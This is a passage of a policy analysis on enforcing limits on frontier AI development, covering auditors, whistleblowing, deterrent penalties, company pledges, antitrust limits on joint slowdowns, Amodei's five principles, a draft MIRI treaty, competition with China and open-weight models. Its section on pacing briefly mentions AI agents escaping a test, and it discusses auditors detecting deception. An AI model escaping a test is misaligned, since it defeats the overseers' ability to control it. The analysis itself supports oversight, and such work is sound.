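Non-profit evaluators face a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). An evaluator that needs a company's models to search the company's records can hardly avoid relying on the company's money unless somebody else pays. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. That could provide a standard for independence, but it would come at least a year after the proposed start of the research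 compute cap.

The usual comparison is with bank supervisors, who work inside the largest banks. Supervisors have legal powers, however, and a bank can't end the arrangement over a finding it dislikes, whereas Anthropic could. A law guaranteeing access would remove this weakness even if the same people did the work.

### Witnesses

Auditors can miss what employees know. Lifland and colleagues think that interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protections in a law on automated AI research.

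Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, as they might with a large hidden training run, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%. If only a team of five knows that its project has been mislabelled, the chance is 14%. Regular interviews under oath would raise both figures, because staying silent is easier than lying to an investigator.

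Whistleblowing may become less reliable as AI does more of the research, since a hidden project would need fewer people. Records of what the AI agents did would then matter more.

### Penalties that outweigh the gain

Larsen and Dean would have companies publish their compute reports where false statements can be punished. The reports would first go in the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or under a law with stronger penalties. Larsen and Dean expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully if they are answerable for them. Those checks would help against honest mistakes and schemes hidden from the leadership, but less against leaders who have decided to lie.

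SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets fines of up to $1 million. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on being evaluated through the Accenture programme, so the maximum fine is less than two days of that spending. A fine of that size would not deter a company that stood to gain months of faster research.

Reputation and conscience aside, a penalty deters a violation only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Under a 60-day waiting period, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections loses about 20 days of progress per model, which it could avoid by cheating. Suppose each day is worth $10 million to the developer. The penalty could be a fine or a halt to all its capabilities research.

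| Chance of detection | Fine needed to outweigh the gain | Length of halt needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $222 million | 22 days |
| 50% | $400 million | 40 days |
| 10% | $2 billion | 200 days |

Unlike a fine, a halt doesn't require anyone to estimate what a day of lead is worth. It would also undo some of the damage, whereas a fine leaves the company with the more capable model. But either penalty might fail to deter a company that expected to reach decisive capabilities before auditors caught it, which is a reason for companies to report every two weeks rather than once a year.

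Personal liability could deter cheating more than a larger fine on the company, because an executive may gain much less from cheating than the company does. Under American law, executives who wilfully certify a false financial report can go to prison, and they could be made to certify compute figures under similar penalties. Ordinary liability for harm, which Amodei wants to preserve, would do little to deter this cheating, because a company that secretly ignores a waiting period may not have injured anyone who could sue.

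### Trade secrets, customers' privacy and cost

To classify research jobs, an auditor has to see code, data and plans that would be valuable to a rival. Compute totals are also sensitive, and Anthropic names compute as an example of information it can't share publicly. Auditors could see everything but publish only a few percentages. If those revealed too much, a regulator could receive them in confidence, since Lifland does not consider publication essential. Lifland and colleagues also suggest using AI auditors, because a company can erase an AI system's memory after the audit.

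Secrecy protects a company from its rivals, but it also stops outsiders from judging the evaluators. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell a rigorous inquiry from a friendly one and companies can learn from each other's safety methods. She accepts that trade secrets will prevent full openness. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies forced to publish all the code from their safety research might keep their best models' code out of it, making the research less relevant. They would exempt code that reveals how a model is built and let researchers ask the auditor for other exemptions.

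The log that Larsen and Dean propose would include the text of customers' exchanges, except where a customer's contract forbids the company to keep it. For those customers, the log would record only the account, the model, the amount of text, and similar details, so an auditor couldn't tell whether such an account was being used to do AI research for the company. Equipment that inspects data-centre traffic directly could reveal this, but it would intrude more on privacy. Lifland and colleagues say only that technical measures may be able to limit that harm.

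The cost of checking is easier to justify for a few frontier companies than for the whole industry. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic expects to invest more than twice that amount annually in Accenture's evaluation. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies could set up the logs before any slowdown becomes law. Legislators would then learn what auditing costs and how large its errors are before anyone had a strong reason to cheat.

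## Who can impose the rule, and on whom

An auditor who finds a breach can do little unless somebody has power over the company. That power could come from the company's own pledge, an agreement between companies, a national law or a treaty. A company can make a pledge without anyone else's consent, but the pledge binds only that company. A treaty could bind nearly every developer in the world, but only if the United States and China signed it.

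### Pledges

A company can restrict itself quickly and lift the restriction just as quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing obliges it to keep its experimental 14-day waiting period. Laws against false statements, such as California's SB 53, can punish a company for secretly breaking a pledge, but not for openly withdrawing it.

Amodei thinks good practices can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works best for practices that place little burden on a company. Embedded evaluators might spread this way, but a rival gains more from ignoring a long waiting period than from copying it.

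Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The White House has so far preferred pledges. On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). These terms may make development more careful without slowing it.

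### Agreements between companies

If several companies adopt the same limit together, each has less reason to fear that the others will race ahead. American antitrust law makes this risky because it bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal whatever the motive. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

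In a test case filed on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claims that the companies agreed to slow development and that a slower pace gives subscribers less for their money. They allege that the agreement began with the July employee statement and that the companies largely made it on September 12, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay hours after it appeared.

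The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and that the executives were not merely voicing the same opinion in public. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In their view, the one-company stop that Geoffrey Irving proposed would be lawful, but an agreement of the form "we will stop if you stop" would not.

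Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate safety talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

Both views can be right because they concern different activities. Companies can warn each other about an attack, or share a method for detecting deception, without giving customers a worse product. If they agree on a common waiting period or release delay, they hold back a better product, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

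Few people in Washington want to grant an antitrust exemption. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*,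 argue for a bill that would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. One expert said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The court refused to weigh that benefit against the loss of competition. If judges apply the same reasoning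 to AI, companies can't defend a joint slowdown by showing that it makes people safer.

Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, but it gives less protection. A business review letter states the Justice Department's intentions and does not stop subscribers from suing, though an exemption passed by Congress could stop them. Even with an exemption, an agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, and any of them could leave.

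### Amodei's five principles

A national law removes the antitrust problem because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. It also covers companies that would never have volunteered. Amodei calls his November proposal an early outline of such a law, and its five principles work together.

| Principle | What the law would require | How it could slow development |
| --- | --- | --- |
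| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Only through the time the work takes |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders for risks from biology, hacking and loss of control, among others | The government could block a release, a training run or internal use |
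| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's for outsiders who check safety practices | Not directly |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors | By a predictable amount for each model |
| Pacing the frontier | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry, with no training or deployment beyond set levels unless safety improves to match | By stopping any company that lacks the safeguards |

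The power to block depends on evidence that the first three principles produce. To stop a training run, an agency would need to know what the company planned and how well its safeguards worked, and embedded evaluators could tell it. The waiting period applies even when the evidence is inconclusive, so it provides some delay if the agency is too timid or poorly informed to block anything. Lifland supports the first three principles and the waiting period, but would replace the capability thresholds with caps on research compute.

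Amodei's plan would give the government far more control than the main bill before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill in July. It would require outside verification of the most powerful models, and the verifiers would report at least twice a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop a training run before the model existed.

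Going to court takes longer than issuing an agency order, but it gives the company a hearing before a judge. The hearing matters because the government has already acted without one. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that restricting AI under powers never designed for it, without due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process for the same reason.

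### Regulatory capture and the White House

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. A firm that makes many small custom models for businesses would have to pay them repeatedly.

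The charge is strongest against the principles that require paperwork and staff, because few start-ups could match what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. It is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and so restricts the leading companies most. Its strength also depends on which developers the law covers. A law limited to companies that train frontier models would leave out nearly all the custom models that worry Sacks, but a low compute threshold could bring some of them in. VandeHei and Allen note a difficulty with excluding such models, since safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

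President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". According to Huamani, he also asked why the companies' leaders wanted rules that would, if strongly implemented, drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This conflicts with Sacks's charge that the rules would protect the leading companies from competition, unless the two men were describing different rules or different levels of strictness.

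Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, so a law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Forecasts of delay that assume a waiting period from January 2027 therefore look politically very optimistic.

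### A draft treaty

A national law doesn't reach developers abroad. The most detailed proposal for covering them is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It includes the full text of an example treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council, and other countries would join later.

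The treaty limits training by the total number of operations:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Some models already published by 2025 exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

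To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The two limits fit together well because 16 H100s, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The weak point is that a hundred groups of chips, each just within the limit, could together reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if their owners could link them with fast enough connections.

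Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because otherwise better algorithms would make the same amount of compute more dangerous each year. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold fall. The ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on different kinds of AI, and research that would undermine the inspections. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

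In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is less confident that governments could police research, because algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, any compute outside the treaty's control also becomes more powerful. Carlsmith adds that stopping everyone is simpler than deciding together when to proceed. An international body might have to see a new model's algorithms before approving it, and rival countries would be reluctant to share them.

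Countries that stayed outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would impose sanctions first, then use whatever other means they chose to disrupt the project. The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

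Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress could weaken it. They wrote that if AI could already automate much of AI development, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point has arrived or is close. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to include more intrusive inspections than the published draft or, as *AI breakout time* proposes, require the withdrawal of some existing models.

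### Plan A and the road to a treaty

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a broader set of policies. In its scenario, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates AI at home. Lifland and colleagues now think the United States could instead start with domestic limits, such as minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work, and extend them to other countries as early as possible. Many of the same rules could work both domestically and internationally, with some changes.

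Lifland treats Plan A and the MIRI treaty, which he calls Plan S, as two deals the United States could seek while pausing its own AI development. If talks failed, he would turn to Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China down too.

Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little trust. Amodei says the White House has already moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also supports international talks, but as the last of the three steps in his September plan, and "to the extent this is possible".

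### Whether a slowdown hands the lead to China

The most common objection to a national slowdown is that China would continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues share this concern, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

Amodei opposes a general pause for three reasons: he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The China argument is therefore only part of his position, and even a reliable treaty would leave the other two reasons in place. To preserve the United States' lead while development slows, he would combine regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to data centres over the internet, better protection for model weights, and action against distillation.

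In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that people should look at America's lead over China in compute rather than its lead in research. America's research is only a few months ahead, but the country has about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed, for example under a compute cap, while continuing to deploy AI.

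More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but research speed grows more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. The American laboratory could then match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

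These figures can also show how strict a cap the United States could adopt without losing its lead. Suppose both laboratories normally use 66% of their compute for research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and only the American one is under a cap. A 19% cap would make them equally fast. Under a 15% cap, the American laboratory would be about 11% slower than its rival, so it would slowly lose that lead.

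In addition to the argument about research speed, Parrack argues that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. Parrack adds that slower development would give American companies time to protect their models. Without that protection, China could steal much of the lead overnight.

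Parrack adds that companies might lose no time by keeping a steady pace, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is the least certain part of the argument, because a cap on compute doesn't in itself stop agents from escaping a test. The time saved depends on whether companies use the slower pace to prevent such failures.

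Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail:

- China might pool its compute in one project while American companies stayed separate. If the largest American laboratory had a quarter of its country's compute, to take an invented figure, its advantage over a fully pooled Chinese project would be 2.25 to 1. By the square-root rule, it would do research only 1.5 times as fast.
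- Export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, which would erode the advantage that makes a slowdown affordable.
- The United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind by accident. The risk is real because a country can't easily see how good its rival's unreleased models are.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that "national compute totals are not what matter", because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. It judged that China had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. But it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. If that is right and export controls hold, pooling its chips will help China less over time.

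The other reply to the China objection is that China's progress depends partly on America's. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms and models to steal. *America First*, an essay prompted by a strong release from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also calls it very plausible that pacing American capabilities would slow open models elsewhere. Nobody has measured this dependence well. The more China relies on copying, the less of its lead America loses by slowing down. If Chinese laboratories could progress as fast without American work, this argument would add nothing to Parrack's.

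People who favour talks with China also disagree about how to get it to negotiate. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 suggest that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its advantage in compute (Anthropic). Lifland thinks an American pause would show that the United States is serious. A cap on research compute might satisfy both, since the United States would visibly give something up but keep its chips.

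### Developers outside the rule

The rule affects how quickly a rival it doesn't cover catches up. Suppose such a rival finishes each model 180 days after the hypothetical developer's original schedule, progresses at the same rate, and copies nothing.

| Rule on the leading developer | Delay to its fourth model | When the rival overtakes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 more days before release | None | Never |
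| One 180-day ban on large training runs | 90 days | Never, but the lead is halved |
| 60-day wait | 40 days | With the twelfth model, after about four years |
| Nine-month wait | 150 days | With the fifth model |
| 15% cap on research compute | 332 days | With the third model |

The leader loses its lead fastest under the rules that cause the most delay, so a treaty would help most with those rules. A rival with less compute would take longer to catch up. A capability threshold is harder to place in the table, because the leader loses no time if its safeguards are ready. But if the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, one developer outside the rule that crosses the threshold without safeguards may be enough to defeat its purpose.

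A waiting period that applies only inside the company lets customers, who may include foreign laboratories, use the new model at once. For 60 days, a foreign laboratory could use an American model in its research while the model's own developer could not. A uniform rule, which delays customers too, would prevent this. Blocking suspicious accounts would be cheaper but less reliable.

### Open-weight models

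Open-weight models weaken some rules even if every company obeys them, especially release delays meant to prevent misuse and capability thresholds that rely on a classifier as the safeguard.

Open-weight models also limit the useful length of a waiting period. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best American one. Engineers under a 90-day wait have no reason to use it, because their own permitted models are better. But if the wait is nine months, the open model is three months ahead of those models. Unless the rule also covers other developers' models, engineers can use the open one instead, which reduces the effective wait to about six months.

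A cap on research compute is harder to evade with an open model, because research counts towards the cap whichever model is used. An open model could still make each permitted chip-hour more productive. A ceiling on training runs has a different weakness, because developers can start from published weights instead of training a model from scratch. If officials count only the operations in the new run, a developer could take a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, improve it with another 10²³, and stay within the MIRI treaty's upper limit.
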